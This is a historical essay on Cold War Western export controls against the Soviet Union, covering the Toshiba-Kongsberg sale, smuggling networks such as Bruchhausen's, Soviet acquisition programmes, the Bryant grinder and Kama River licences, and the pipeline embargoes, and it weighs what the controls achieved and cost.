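Machines of this size weigh more than 100 tonnes, yet no Western government seems to have noticed them until 1985. By the usual account, Hitori Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, lost his job and threatened to expose the deal unless somebody paid him. When nobody did, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the sale together from a series of clues. Both accounts may be partly true, but neither credits customs checks or licensing officers with the discovery. Wrubel reports that managers at Toshiba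 Machine meanwhile burned incriminating files.

American officials told the Norwegian government in January 1987, and the Norwegians, who were used to American complaints about lax controls, took the news calmly. The public learned of it in April 1987 from a Detroit newspaper. The punishments came quickly after that, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) set them out by date. In Japan:

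- Police raided 14 offices and homes, and charged two senior Toshiba Machine officials, who faced at most three years in prison.
- The government barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year, a penalty that King's College London values at more than $100 million.
- C. Itoh lost the right to sell machine tools to the bloc for three months, and Wako Koeki got a warning letter.
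- The chairman and the president of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned, although its own inquiry found that it had known nothing.

Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading subsidiary but could do little to punish the people involved. Police investigated eight of them and charged one, a sales manager, with giving false information to the licensing authorities. Norwegian law allowed only two years to prosecute an export offence, and that limit expired for the rest on 4 June 1987.

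Members of Congress wanted to punish the companies, and one of them smashed a Toshiba radio in public. By September 1987 the administration had refused to renew a distribution licence for Toshiba's American arm and started an audit, but the State Department was arguing that mandatory sanctions would make allies less willing to cooperate. The sanctions that Congress passed in 1988 barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years but left Toshiba's televisions and computers on sale. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, gives a different account, in which the White House banned all imports of Toshiba products.

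### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quiet?

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. The propeller is one of the loudest parts, because its blades cause pressure changes that make the water bubble (cavitation) and because they cut through the uneven wake of the hull and fins. Accurate, well-shaped blades reduce both kinds of noise. Soviet commanders had learned from John Walker, a US Navy man whose spy ring sold secrets to the KGB, how easily the Americans could track their submarines. Wrubel treats this warning as the reason for the purchase.

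American officials claimed that the damage was very large. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over the next 15 to 20 years to make up for it. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO specialists could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but now had to be within 10. King's College London found estimates of the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that the figures can hardly be based on measurements.

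The dates make it hard to believe that the machines started the quieting:

| When | Machines in Leningrad | Soviet attack submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | None | The Victor III class, much quieter than earlier boats, enters service |
| April 1981 | Kongsberg signs its contract | The Mike, Sierra and Akula classes are already under design or construction |
| 1983 | Deliveries begin, and two nine-axis machines are in place by December | Shipyards launch the first Mike and the first Sierra |
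| 1984 | The last nine-axis machines arrive, and the five-axis machines are running by late in the year | A shipyard launches the first Akula |

The Mike, Sierra and Akula submarines alarmed the US Navy. Wrubel cites a report that they were 100 times quieter than older Soviet submarines and that the Soviet Union had made advances of its own. The first boats of these classes can hardly have owed their quietness to machines that were still arriving or being set up. American officials first thought that the nine-axis machines cut submarine propellers, but by June 1987 they believed that the five-axis machines did this and that the nine-axis machines were for aircraft carriers. If the later view is right, the sale could not have helped any submarine before about the end of 1984.

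A submarine's pumps, turbines and gears also make noise, which a better propeller does not reduce. Soviet engineers were working on the problem in several ways. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, reports that Soviet military intelligence had obtained a Western acoustic analyser to help make submarines quieter.

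The Japanese government disputed the American damage estimates in the summer of 1987. Interests on the American side may have pushed the estimates up. Wicken mentions the trade conflict with Japan and the US Navy's campaign for a larger budget among the factors behind the dispute.

The machines may well have been useful anyway. With eight of them, a shipyard could make accurate propellers faster and more consistently, both for later submarines and as replacements on older ones. The sale probably sped up a programme that was already working. No public estimate separates the propellers' effect on submarine noise from that of other changes, so the size of the gain can only be guessed.

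### Werner Bruchhausen's front companies

Bruchhausen, an electronics engineer, set up four companies in Southern California in October 1974, all at one address in Marina del Rey, and added eight more over the next few years. Anatoli Maluta, a naturalised American born in Kharkov, managed the purchasing with an assistant, Sabina Dorn Tittel. The goods went to other companies that Bruchhausen owned or worked with in West Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee described the network in 1982, and the website *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)* reproduces their summary.

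The companies bought more than $10.5 million worth of electronics between 1977 and 1980 and made over 300 shipments without the proper licences. The average shipment was worth about $35,000, less than a hundredth of the price of one Toshiba machine. On export declarations, Maluta described the contents in vague terms such as "electricals" and gave West Germany as the destination, which attracted no attention. From there the goods usually went on to Switzerland or Austria and then east. Company executives told one another that they broke no German law because the goods only passed through and never formally entered the country. Hans-Jürgen Koenig, a manager who later talked to American investigators, doubted this, pointing out that goods in transit also needed a German licence.

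Koenig's account also explains why the ring dealt in equipment for making chips, which controls had made scarce enough to be worth smuggling. He had planned to sell ordinary electronic components to Eastern Europe, but profits were poor because customers there could easily get them from West Germany and Austria. Then in 1978 a Bulgarian buyer asked for American etching machines, die bonders and ball bonders (which attach fine wires to a chip), and Koenig passed the request to Maluta. The inquiry became an official order that September.

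The ring also sold at least four Fairchild/Xincom memory testers, one to a Hungarian company and three to a buyer in East Germany. This kind of tester was on an official Soviet shopping list. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that Soviet engineers obtained one and copied its design, saving several hundred man-years of work, though it did not name the supplier.

The people involved avoided naming Soviet-bloc customers on the telephone, used the code 7200 for Bulgarian orders and set aside $150,000 for Maluta's legal fees in case of arrest. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan led Washington to promise tighter controls, they met in London in February 1980 to discuss new methods. Maluta said he had noticed no extra enforcement, and they decided they did not need new methods. The partnership broke up a few months later, when Bruchhausen searched the California office and found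 that Maluta had been overcharging him by 10 to 20 percent.

In June 1981 a German and an American customs agent obtained the sales records of an Austrian dealer in the network. They found, for example, that microwave receivers ostensibly for the Yugoslav defence ministry had gone to a state trading organisation in Moscow. That August, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Bruchhausen, Maluta, Tittel and the Austrian. Bruchhausen was sentenced five or six years later, at 47. The Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc* reported that the judge gave him 15 years in prison and a $15,000 fine on 15 counts of wire fraud. Bruchhausen complained that large American corporations had used the same loopholes abroad without being punished.

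His sentence was far heavier than anything the Japanese or Norwegian defendants faced, although the goods in his trial were worth only about $6 million. Prosecutors in California could use a general fraud law with a long maximum sentence. In Norway, the time limit for prosecuting the export offence had passed, and falsifying documents was one of the few charges left.

### The VAX computers

Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX machines were among the most powerful minicomputers of their day, and Soviet chip designers wanted them for computer-aided design. In late 1983, Richard Mueller tried to supply the Soviet Union with seven of the larger models, along with related hardware and software. He had them bought in the United States on behalf of dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany, so the American paperwork did not list a Soviet customer. Swedish and West German officers seized much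 of the equipment on its way to the Soviet Union.

This was the last of many deals. The Office of the Secretary of Defense traced Mueller's work for the Soviet bloc to the early 1970s and estimated that he had delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983. At one time he had more than 75 companies in six countries. He met his customers in Moscow, where Western police could not watch him. Two years after the seizure he was still at large, wanted in West Germany and the United States.

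Galeev and Sastry say that the Bruchhausen and VAX diversions directly helped Soviet missile and aircraft design. That seems too strong for the VAX shipment, since the Soviet Union never received much of it, although Mueller's earlier deliveries may have helped. The VAX case is better evidence that sending a shipment through several countries gives several governments a chance to stop it. Toshiba Machine shipped directly, so only Japan had that chance once the Norwegian numerical controllers were on board.

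### What Moscow ordered

Western governments' main source on how the Soviet buyers worked was Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who passed documents to French intelligence in the early 1980s under the code name Farewell. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* credits him with exposing the system. The 1985 white paper published much of the content of the Farewell documents. The documents apparently omit technology for strategic nuclear submarines, so they probably do not cover everything the Soviet Union bought or stole.

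The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) handled requests from weapons designers. Twelve industries sent in lists of the Western hardware and documents they wanted, sometimes naming the company that had them. The commission approved the requests, attached a budget and assigned them to collectors. It set aside about half a billion rubles a year, which American analysts valued at $1.4 billion. The main collectors were the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU) and their East European partners. Directorate T, the KGB department for scientific and technical intelligence, had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The collectors met roughly a third of the requests each year, at least in part.

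The VPK mostly wanted single samples to study. The Ministry of Foreign Trade ran a separate programme with the intelligence services to buy production equipment in quantity, using diverters like Mueller. The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes them as independent businessmen who worked for a fee or commission, signed contracts in Moscow and arranged their own front companies and shipping. Moscow paid by letter of credit and faced almost no legal risk. Western officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries involved in such deals. In one year in the early 1970s, the programme brought in 30 crystal pullers, 99 diffusion furnaces, three chip testers and ten machines for aligning circuit patterns. By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of it for packaging. In a 1982 report reprinted in the Congressional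 Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), the CIA counted hundreds of items for assembly and testing, including bonders.

These findings complicate the Bucy Report's advice to worry about know-how more than products. Pentagon analysts concluded in 1985 that protecting dual-use products was just as important, because Soviet engineers copied samples of them. They had copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they kept most of its part number. The analysts also expected copying to get harder as chips became more complex.

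Several documents from the 1980s give figures of 70 to 76 percent for the role of illegal or controlled acquisitions, but the figures measure different things. According to the white paper, about 76 percent of the acquisitions since 1976 that Soviet officials judged most significant for military research were "probably" under some form of Western control, which included secrecy classification as well as export licensing. These acquisitions amounted to several hundred items in each five-year plan, while the VPK programme collected more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents in total over the five years to 1980. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 panel report that drew on the Farewell documents, puts the share under export controls at about 70 percent and does not limit it to the most significant items. The CIA also used a figure of about 70 percent,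 but for the share of the technology most vital to Soviet weapons that the KGB, the GRU and the East European services had procured.

These figures don't mean that the Soviet Union got 70 or 76 percent of what the West tried to withhold. To calculate that share, we would need to know how many controlled items Soviet buyers tried and failed to get, or didn't seek because of the controls. The National Academies panel noted that the controlled share of acquisitions was much the same in 1981 to 1985, when controls were tighter, as in the five years before. That could mean the tightening failed, but the share would also have stayed the same if the tightening had cut controlled and uncontrolled acquisitions by the same proportion.

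The buyers did not always make good use of what they got. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer, and that ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. The white paper's estimates of the money saved come from Soviet managers, who, it acknowledges, tended to exaggerate.

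### Why the controls leaked

CoCom had no investigators and could not punish anybody. Its permanent secretariat had about a dozen people and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. Wrubel takes these details from Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who wanted a stronger CoCom. A subcommittee let members compare their enforcement methods, but a government that ignored a breach faced only complaints. The United States often overlooked its allies' breaches because it feared that pressing them would break up CoCom.

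Companies noticed when others evaded the controls. In 1976 Cyril Bath, an American machine-tool maker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, but changed its mind after learning that a French supplier was selling similar presses, and sent the case to CoCom. CoCom rejected the application because France had neither submitted its sales for approval nor admitted to them. Cyril Bath had followed the rules and lost the order, while the Soviet buyers got their presses from France. Wicken writes that many business people in Norway saw the rules as a way for the United States to win trade from other Western countries. An employee who believes this has less reason to refuse a profitable but illegal order.

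Staffing also varied widely between countries. Norway had six officials to oversee export licences in 1987, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. In Japan, MITI decided on exports without review by the defence or foreign ministries. A licensing officer with hundreds of applications and no engineer to consult was unlikely to know that the TDP 70/110 was not a real product.

Both governments changed their systems within months. MITI raised its number of licensing officers from ten to fifteen, brought in about ten outside technical specialists and set up a council that examined sensitive applications every week. A Japanese law of September 1987 raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and the maximum export ban on a company from one year to three. Norway's government proposed extending the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten and allowing prison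 terms of up to five years. Its bill also covered negligence and accomplices, and extended controls to services, goods in transit and exports to third countries. These extensions fit the Kongsberg case, since the firm had sent controllers to Japan and technicians to Leningrad. Toshiba and other large Japanese companies set up their own compliance programmes.

The United States relied more on policing its ports. In the early 1980s the Customs Service launched Operation Exodus, in which inspectors picked out suspicious shipments of sensitive technology, referred them to specialists and investigated the companies behind them. In 1985 Congress increased penalties, with company fines of up to $1 million or five times the value of the goods, and made it a crime to attempt or conspire to break the export laws. Port checks suited cases like Bruchhausen's, in which expensive testers left Los Angeles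 labelled "electricals", but they could not stop a machine that a Japanese firm built in Japan. At a special CoCom meeting in July 1987 the other members agreed to pay more attention to licensing and enforcement, but each country remained responsible for its own.

**Re-exports and transit.** A German or Japanese buyer of an American machine needed American permission to resell it. No other CoCom member imposed such a rule on its own goods. Several allies saw the rule as American interference in their affairs, and their officials had little reason to help enforce it. Under CoCom's own paper system, the importing government certified that goods had arrived and would not leave again without its approval. A dealer could evade this check by naming a false customer or mislabelling a crate.

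The neutral countries lay outside even this system. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were convenient places to send controlled goods through. Finland was a harder case because it shared a long border with the Soviet Union and could not risk offending it. *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) reports that the KGB had six technology collectors in Helsinki in 1975, compared with nine in London and 22 in Paris, and that in 1979 the Finnish security police believed "substantial amounts" of embargoed technology were passing through the country. The police caught some of the Finns involved, and the courts sent them to prison.

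The Bucy group had wanted to sell neutral countries only what the United States would sell to Moscow. Congress instead offered an incentive. Under the 1985 amendments, a non-member that agreed to controls comparable to CoCom's could get the same licensing treatment as a member, so a neutral government could cooperate without joining an alliance. Finland already had the means to do so discreetly. Exporters needed official permission to sell to the Soviet Union, and the central bank handled the payments, so officials could block a re-export through ordinary trade administration. Jensen-Eriksen concludes that the United States succeeded in bringing Finland into the embargo. The Finns feared losing American technology, but they also wanted closer ties with the West so that they would depend less on Soviet trade.

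Western governments had the least control over a machine once it was inside the Soviet Union. A buyer could sign a promise of civilian use, and Western officials had almost no way to check it later. At the Baltic shipyard, the engineers who had helped install the milling machines were the Westerners best placed to see how they were used. The CIA's 1982 report called this kind of breach "in-place diversion" and cited two huge floating dry docks that the Soviet Union had legally bought from the West for civilian ships. The navy took one for its Pacific fleet in 1978 and the other for its Northern Fleet in 1981. They were the only docks in either fleet's area that could service the new Kiev-class aircraft carriers. The Kama River factory, which the Soviet Union had equipped with Western machinery imported legally under licence, likewise supplied trucks to the army in Afghanistan.

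## What happened when the West fought over ordinary industrial and energy equipment?

The Soviet Union usually got the equipment, either by buying it from another Western country or by making a poorer version itself. Where the record allows an estimate, the delay was about a year. Smuggling played little part in these disputes. Western governments knew what the Soviets were buying and argued with exporters and one another about whether to allow it.

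### The Bryant grinders

The US Commerce Department revoked licences to export precision grinders for miniature ball bearings to the Soviet Union in 1961, then granted them in 1972. A ball bearing turns smoothly only if the grooves its balls roll in are almost perfectly round. The miniature bearings in precision instruments need an especially accurate internal grinder to finish the inside surfaces of their rings. The Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont sold such a machine, the Centalign-B.

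The military worry was about gyroscopes, spinning wheels that hold their direction while a missile turns, so that its guidance system can work out where the missile is heading. Friction in the bearings makes the wheel drift, which sends the warhead off course. Critics said the sale had helped Moscow build accurate missiles. Sutton's *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy*, a polemic against Western trade with the Soviet Union, lists American ball bearings for missile guidance under the heading of the Soviet missile threat.

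GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a review of eight disputed licences by Congress's auditors, is the best evidence of what officials knew. The Commerce Department removed the companies' names, but the machines and dates match the Bryant sale. The officials who approved the sale knew that the grinders could, and probably would, significantly ease a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. The auditors did not mention missile guidance or trace where the bearings went.

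The Soviet Union could be short of precision bearings and still be able to make some. In May 1949 Stalin signed the order for a plant near Moscow to make precision bearings for rocket gyroscopes, according to the plant's own history, OK-Loza's *Loza. Brief summary of the plant and workers settlement history*. Soviet engineers also began flight tests of missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1973, so they must have designed the guidance before the American grinders could contribute much. The machines may have mattered more for production. A factory that picks a few good bearings out of many rejects can equip test rockets, but equipping hundreds of missiles is much easier with machines that make good bearings consistently. The sale plausibly helped the Soviet missile force, but nobody has measured by how much.

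Four months before the approval, the interagency committee on licences voted unanimously to refuse a licence for the grinders, although it knew that several foreign firms made comparable machines and that CoCom had declined to control them. Its advice reached the White House just before President Nixon's 1972 visit to Moscow. After Nixon returned, officials reopened the case, citing foreign availability. This contradicted Nixon's own policy that officials should ignore foreign availability when an export would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware.

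The Commerce Department then sent a technician to a Swiss bearing maker that had reportedly sold both miniature bearings and grinders to the Soviet Union. The technician watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and judged them comparable "without reservation". The Defense Department withdrew its objection, and the committee reversed its decision with little discussion.

A demonstration on one factory floor tests quality, but it doesn't settle whether the Swiss could have delivered as many machines as soon, which Congress made part of the test in 1979. The other opinions in favour came from the exporter and the machine-tool trade association, which both had an interest in the answer. Still, the finding is hard to dismiss, because Switzerland was outside CoCom. The Defense Department never considered whether the Swiss might agree to stop selling.

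### Gear cutters and the Kama River plant

Trucks gave officials more trouble than grinders because both armies and farms use them. In May 1971 Nixon allowed an American company to export 311 gear-cutting machines, which were standard in the car industry, to three Soviet vehicle plants. CoCom did not embargo these machines, so the United States had been alone in refusing to sell them, and other countries could sell equivalents without seeking approval.

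Nixon had already turned the company down three times. Between refusals, officials considered trading the licence for Soviet help over American prisoners in Vietnam, but Moscow publicly rejected the link. At one stage the Secretary of Defense argued that the machines would substantially improve Soviet military capabilities. By the third refusal, the Defense Department expected the effect to be very small, if any. The GAO auditors could not find out why Nixon finally agreed.

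Meanwhile the Soviet Union was building a giant truck plant on the Kama River, with machinery from many Western countries. In 1972 the United States licensed five milling machines for it. Three were numerically controlled, the first goods on CoCom's embargo list that the United States had approved for the project. Technical reviewers found that Sweden, West Germany and Italy could supply similar machines. Nobody visited a factory to check, and some of the evidence came from the license applicant. A stricter review would probably have made little difference, since Nixon had already decided that American firms should take part.

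The 1975 licence for the plant's computer came with more elaborate conditions. Officials feared that Soviet weapons designers would use its spare capacity, so a task force led by the Defense Department wrote ten safeguards, including a requirement that the American company keep staff on site for four or five years. The company refused to let those employees collect data on computer use for the US government, because Soviet police might have charged them with espionage. As a compromise, a representative of the Kama River plant sent monthly usage reports to the US Embassy in Moscow, and the American company countersigned them. When the auditors later tried to confirm that the licence included all the safeguards, the Commerce Department could not find it.

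The safeguards also covered the wrong risk. Even if the computer had been used only for foundry work, the plant would still have made trucks, and the army would still have received some of them. The plant's trucks reached Afghanistan this way, without anyone diverting a machine or breaking a promise about its use.

Refusing to sell the American machines would probably not have left the Soviet army short of transport. European makers were competing for the orders, and the Soviet Union already had other truck plants. In a planned economy the army could also claim trucks first, so any shortage would have fallen mainly on farms and building sites. Western machinery did increase the supply of trucks, and the army got some of the benefit. Preventing that would have required all the suppliers to refuse, denying the Soviet Union a civilian industry to hurt its army.

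### The pipe embargo of 1962

Around 1960 the Soviet Union began work on the Friendship pipeline to carry oil to Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. It was about 3,750 kilometres long and needed some 725,000 tons of pipe, according to the CIA's *Petroleum Pipeline Transport from the USSR*. Soviet mills did not yet make the widest pipe, about a metre across, in significant quantities. Time's *The Allies* reported that Moscow was seeking 40 percent of the 2.5 million tons of pipe for its whole oil and gas network from abroad, mostly from West Germany and Italy.

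In 1961 the United States proposed that NATO embargo large pipe. *What's in a pipe?*, a study of the dispute, describes how members argued over whether a steel tube was a strategic good. In *Memorandum by the Ambassador at Large*, the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson defended the embargo on military grounds. He argued that transport was probably the weakest part of the Soviet military system, and that a pipeline to Central Europe would simplify supply and free railway wagons for other loads. Oil exports also earned foreign currency. The British replied, in Thompson's words, that "a fat Russian is a good Russian", meaning that the West gained when Soviet living standards rose.

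Thompson admitted that the wisdom of the original decision was debatable and that the Soviet Union could undoubtedly make the pipe itself. He hoped that switching to its own pipe would upset a planned economy that had no slack. By then he was mainly worried about the alliance, because Washington had pressed West Germany, Italy and Japan hard and could not easily let Britain go its own way.

Three West German steel firms signed contracts for 163,000 tons of pipe in October 1962, and the next month the NATO Council recommended an embargo over British protests. Only West Germany turned the recommendation into a binding order. According to The Spectator's *Steel Embargo* (1963), the order survived in parliament because the Christian Democrats left the chamber, leaving the vote to overturn it five members short of a quorum. The magazine predicted that the embargo would only delay the pipeline.

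The Friendship pipeline was due in 1963 but was not finished until September 1964, and NATO staff blamed the embargo for the delay. The embargo may not have caused all of it. Work on the Soviet section was already late in May 1962, six months before the embargo, because large pipe was scarce. Soviet mills at Chelyabinsk then produced pipe for the line. By autumn 1972 the pipeline had carried 200 million tons of oil, and a second, wider one was under construction.

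Soviet mills did not keep up as pipelines grew larger. In 1982 CIA analysts found that the gas network contained about 17,000 kilometres of imported pipe 1.42 metres across, and that Soviet mills still could not mass-produce pipe of that size strong enough for high pressure. The embargo had pushed Soviet industry to solve one problem, but after NATO lifted it in 1966, the Soviet Union went back to importing the pipe that was harder to make.

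### The Siberian gas pipeline

The next dispute was over equipment for pumping gas through pipelines. Gas loses pressure to friction as it flows, so a long pipeline needs compressor stations along its route. The export line from the Urengoy field in West Siberia to the Czechoslovak border was 4,650 kilometres long and had 41 planned stations, one about every 115 kilometres. A typical station would have three 25-megawatt gas turbines, two running and one in reserve.

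The turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and sends the hot stream past two sets of blades. One set drives the turbine's own air compressor, and the other drives the pipeline compressor. The gas comes from the pipeline, so a station in the Siberian forest doesn't need a power line. The CIA's *USSR* (1984), a study of Soviet pipeline turbines, estimates that the export line at full capacity would need as much power as a city of about 2.2 million people uses in electricity. Turbines of this general type also generate electricity, including for data centres, so the dispute is the closest Cold War precedent for a control on power equipment.

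The rotor, the turbine's spinning core, is the hardest part to build because its blades have to survive hot gas for tens of thousands of hours. General Electric (GE) had designed the 25-megawatt model, and three European firms were to build 120 of the turbines: Nuovo Pignone of Italy 57, AEG-Kanis of West Germany 42 and John Brown of Britain 21. GE was to supply the rotors under a contract that Multinational Monitor (1982) valued at $175 million. Alsthom-Atlantique of France was the only European company with both a GE licence and the plant to make rotors. Soviet buyers had ordered 40 rotor sets from it in November 1981, a month before the sanctions.

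The two sides disagreed about the pipeline. *Resisting Pipeline Pressures*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objected that European governments were lending Moscow money at as little as 7.8 percent, about half the market rate. Gas sales would then earn foreign currency that could free Soviet resources for the military. European governments wanted to rely less on Middle Eastern oil, and Soviet gas would meet only about 3 percent of their energy needs. They also wanted the equipment orders, because unemployment was near its highest since the 1930s.

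### The sanctions and the allies' refusal

Poland's government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan held Moscow partly responsible, and from 30 December he barred American firms from selling the Soviet Union equipment for refining and transporting oil and gas, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). This stopped GE's shipments, although about 20 rotor sets were already in Europe. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American licences.

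The legal basis for binding the licensees was their contracts with GE, in which they had agreed to follow US rules when selling the technology, or products made with it, to third countries. Alsthom's managers argued that their agreement restricted only sales of the technology itself, and that the United States could not apply a new prohibition to existing contracts.

The companies were in a bad position whichever government they obeyed. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) estimated that dropping the Soviet contract would cost John Brown about $250 million, nearly its parent company's entire net worth. But John Brown relied on GE for essential turbine parts, so an American blacklisting could ruin it as well. Analysts thought most of the firms would have obeyed Washington if their own governments had stayed out of it.

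France ordered its firms to honour their contracts, and Britain used existing legislation to do the same. West Germany and Italy were more hesitant but also backed the project. In late August the French freighter *Borodine* left Le Havre carrying three compressors, and the United States immediately cut off American goods and technology to the contractor Creusot-Loire and to Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company. The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982) reported that six John Brown turbines sailed from Glasgow on 9 September. Margaret Thatcher, normally Reagan's closest ally, said that Britain felt "deeply wounded by a friend", according to War on the Rocks. Europeans also pointed out that Reagan had lifted the American grain embargo, which had hurt American farmers.

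Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November 1982, after the allies agreed to joint studies on trade with the Soviet bloc. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) found that informed Americans disagreed about what the studies were supposed to cover. The office also questioned whether the United States should use export controls to change its allies' policies as much as to pressure the Soviet Union.

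### How much did the sanctions delay?

CIA analysts predicted in August 1982 that the sanctions would delay the new pipeline by about a year. They expected exports to begin on time in 1984 through older pipelines, which had at least 6 billion cubic metres of spare annual capacity, and the new line to reach nearly full volume in 1987. The CIA's *Comments on Scope of Sanctions Involving Oil and Gas Equipment Exports* gave a worse forecast for Moscow, with compressors arriving one to two years after the planned completion in 1985.

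The European firms delivered all 120 turbines between 1983 and 1985. Builders were still working on the pipeline's compressor stations in mid-1984, later than early reports had suggested. *Siberia-Europe gas line nears completion*, in the trade journal *Pipeline News*, gave late 1983 as the expected start-up date, with most of the work ahead of schedule. That winter a Washington official told Time's *East-West* that workers had welded all the pipe together but built only one or two of the 41 stations. A fire at the largest station had also set the work back by perhaps six months, according to Western experts.

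The sanctions stopped GE's rotors for ten and a half months, so a year is a reasonable upper estimate of how long they delayed turbine deliveries. The fire, the climate and slow construction account for an unknown part of the remaining delay. Customers lost less gas than the turbine delays suggest, because the power needed to overcome friction in a pipeline rises with roughly the cube of the flow. A pipeline with half its planned compressor power can therefore still carry about 80 percent of its planned gas. European demand was also below the contracted volumes.

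The Soviet Union easily replaced some American machines. Caterpillar lost its sales of pipelayers, the tractors that lower pipe into a trench, and Komatsu of Japan supplied large numbers of them. The Soviet leadership did not want to depend entirely on European firms for turbines, so it ordered a crash programme at home.

Soviet factories tried throughout the 1970s to put 16- and 25-megawatt turbines into production, but failed. CIA analysts thought imports were partly to blame, because the gas ministry preferred Western turbines and had no reason to push for Soviet ones. The embargo gave the ministry a reason, and annual output of turbines of 10 megawatts or more rose from about 1,000 megawatts in 1981 to 2,100 in 1983. An aircraft-engine plant at Kazan converted old airliner engines, and planned output of this model rose from five units in 1982 to 55 in 1983. Factories that normally supplied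 the electricity, chemical and nuclear industries had to make turbines or parts for pipelines instead.

The results were poor. By 1988 Soviet engineers and gas officials were complaining openly in their trade press, and CIA analysts collected the figures in the CIA's *USSR* (1988), a study of the turbines' reliability:

| Soviet turbine | Performance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GTN-16 (16 MW) | 620 hours between unplanned shutdowns, and out of service 45% of the time | Thousands of hours for Western turbines |
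| GTN-25 (25 MW) | 526 hours between unplanned shutdowns | About 3,000 hours expected by its designers |
| GPA-Ts-16 (16 MW, from airliner engines) | Factory overhaul after 10,000 to 11,000 hours | 41,000 hours for a comparable American turbine in the 1970s |

The export pipeline, which the sanctions targeted, escaped the problems with the new Soviet turbines because imported turbines supplied more than 80 percent of its power. The Soviet models went onto domestic lines. On two major domestic pipelines, they provided nearly half the power and imports only 6 percent. CIA analysts warned that some Soviet regions might run short of gas in winter by 1990. They expected Moscow to go back to buying Western turbines if that happened, and Soviet buyers had reportedly begun making inquiries.

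When the sanctions began, the Soviet Union was running 242 American-designed turbines and had to import spares for the parts exposed to the hottest gas. Soviet buyers repeatedly asked the supplier to resume deliveries. But they normally kept several years' worth of parts in stock, and CIA analysts found no evidence that pipelines had stopped, though some maintenance was probably delayed. A ban on parts would have had to outlast those stocks to do serious damage.

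Perović (2021) judges in *Energy Flow and Embargoes* that the 1962 and 1981–82 embargoes served little purpose because Western Europe wanted Soviet energy and trade far more than the United States did. That judgment is fair for the gas exports. The sanctions did harm Soviet industry by rushing it into producing bad turbines, but Soviet households and factories bore most of the harm, and Moscow ended up with a turbine industry that it had failed to build while it could import turbines.

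### What made the grinder different

There was a stronger case for controlling the Bryant grinder than the truck or pipeline equipment. It made precision bearings, which weapons needed and which were scarce in the Soviet Union, and this one specialised type of machine could relieve the shortage. That is close to the Bucy group's idea of keystone equipment. By contrast, a milling machine at Kama River or a length of oil pipe helped the army mainly by making the whole economy more productive.

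But controls on the grinder faced the same supply problem as controls on the milling machines. The Commerce Department approved both because it believed European firms could provide them. If the technician was right, an American refusal would have sent the order to Switzerland, so Washington would have needed at least Swiss cooperation to keep the grinders from the Soviet Union.

GE's rotor was hard to make. Only one other Western company was equipped to produce it, and Soviet engineers were still struggling with their own version six years later. But its military value was indirect, through the money that gas would earn, and France, which controlled the other supplier, wanted the pipeline built.

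Officials did miss one export with direct military value. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed five systems for recording and analysing seismic data, which the Soviet Union wanted for finding oil. The analysis equipment contained array processors, fast computers that pick out patterns in long streams of signals. The Naval Research Laboratory had seen at once that array processors could help find submarines, and the industry had discussed this openly since 1968. The reviewers compared the equipment's speed and capacity with the existing thresholds and considered how much it would help Soviet oil production, but none of them raised its use against submarines. The GAO auditors could not tell whether the reviewers had been careless or did not know the technology.

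## Did the Cold War controls slow the Soviet military, and what did they cost?

The controls probably slowed the Soviet military in a few technologies, such as chipmaking, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the Soviet economy's weaknesses. The best-known estimate is that they cost the United States $9.3 billion in 1985 alone, mostly in sales that American companies lost in friendly countries.

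### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

American officials usually judged the controls by the West's lead, the number of years it was ahead of the Soviet Union in a technology. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, published an estimate in 1978, and the Pentagon's 1985 white paper on Soviet acquisitions gave two more. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) discuss both sources in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares CoCom with today's controls on China. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* contains a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies, and the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) covers only computers. The 1987 National Academies panel considered dual-use technology as a whole.

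| Estimate | Technology | Lead over the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2 to 5 years |
| Pentagon, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10 to 12 years |
| Pentagon, for the mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years |
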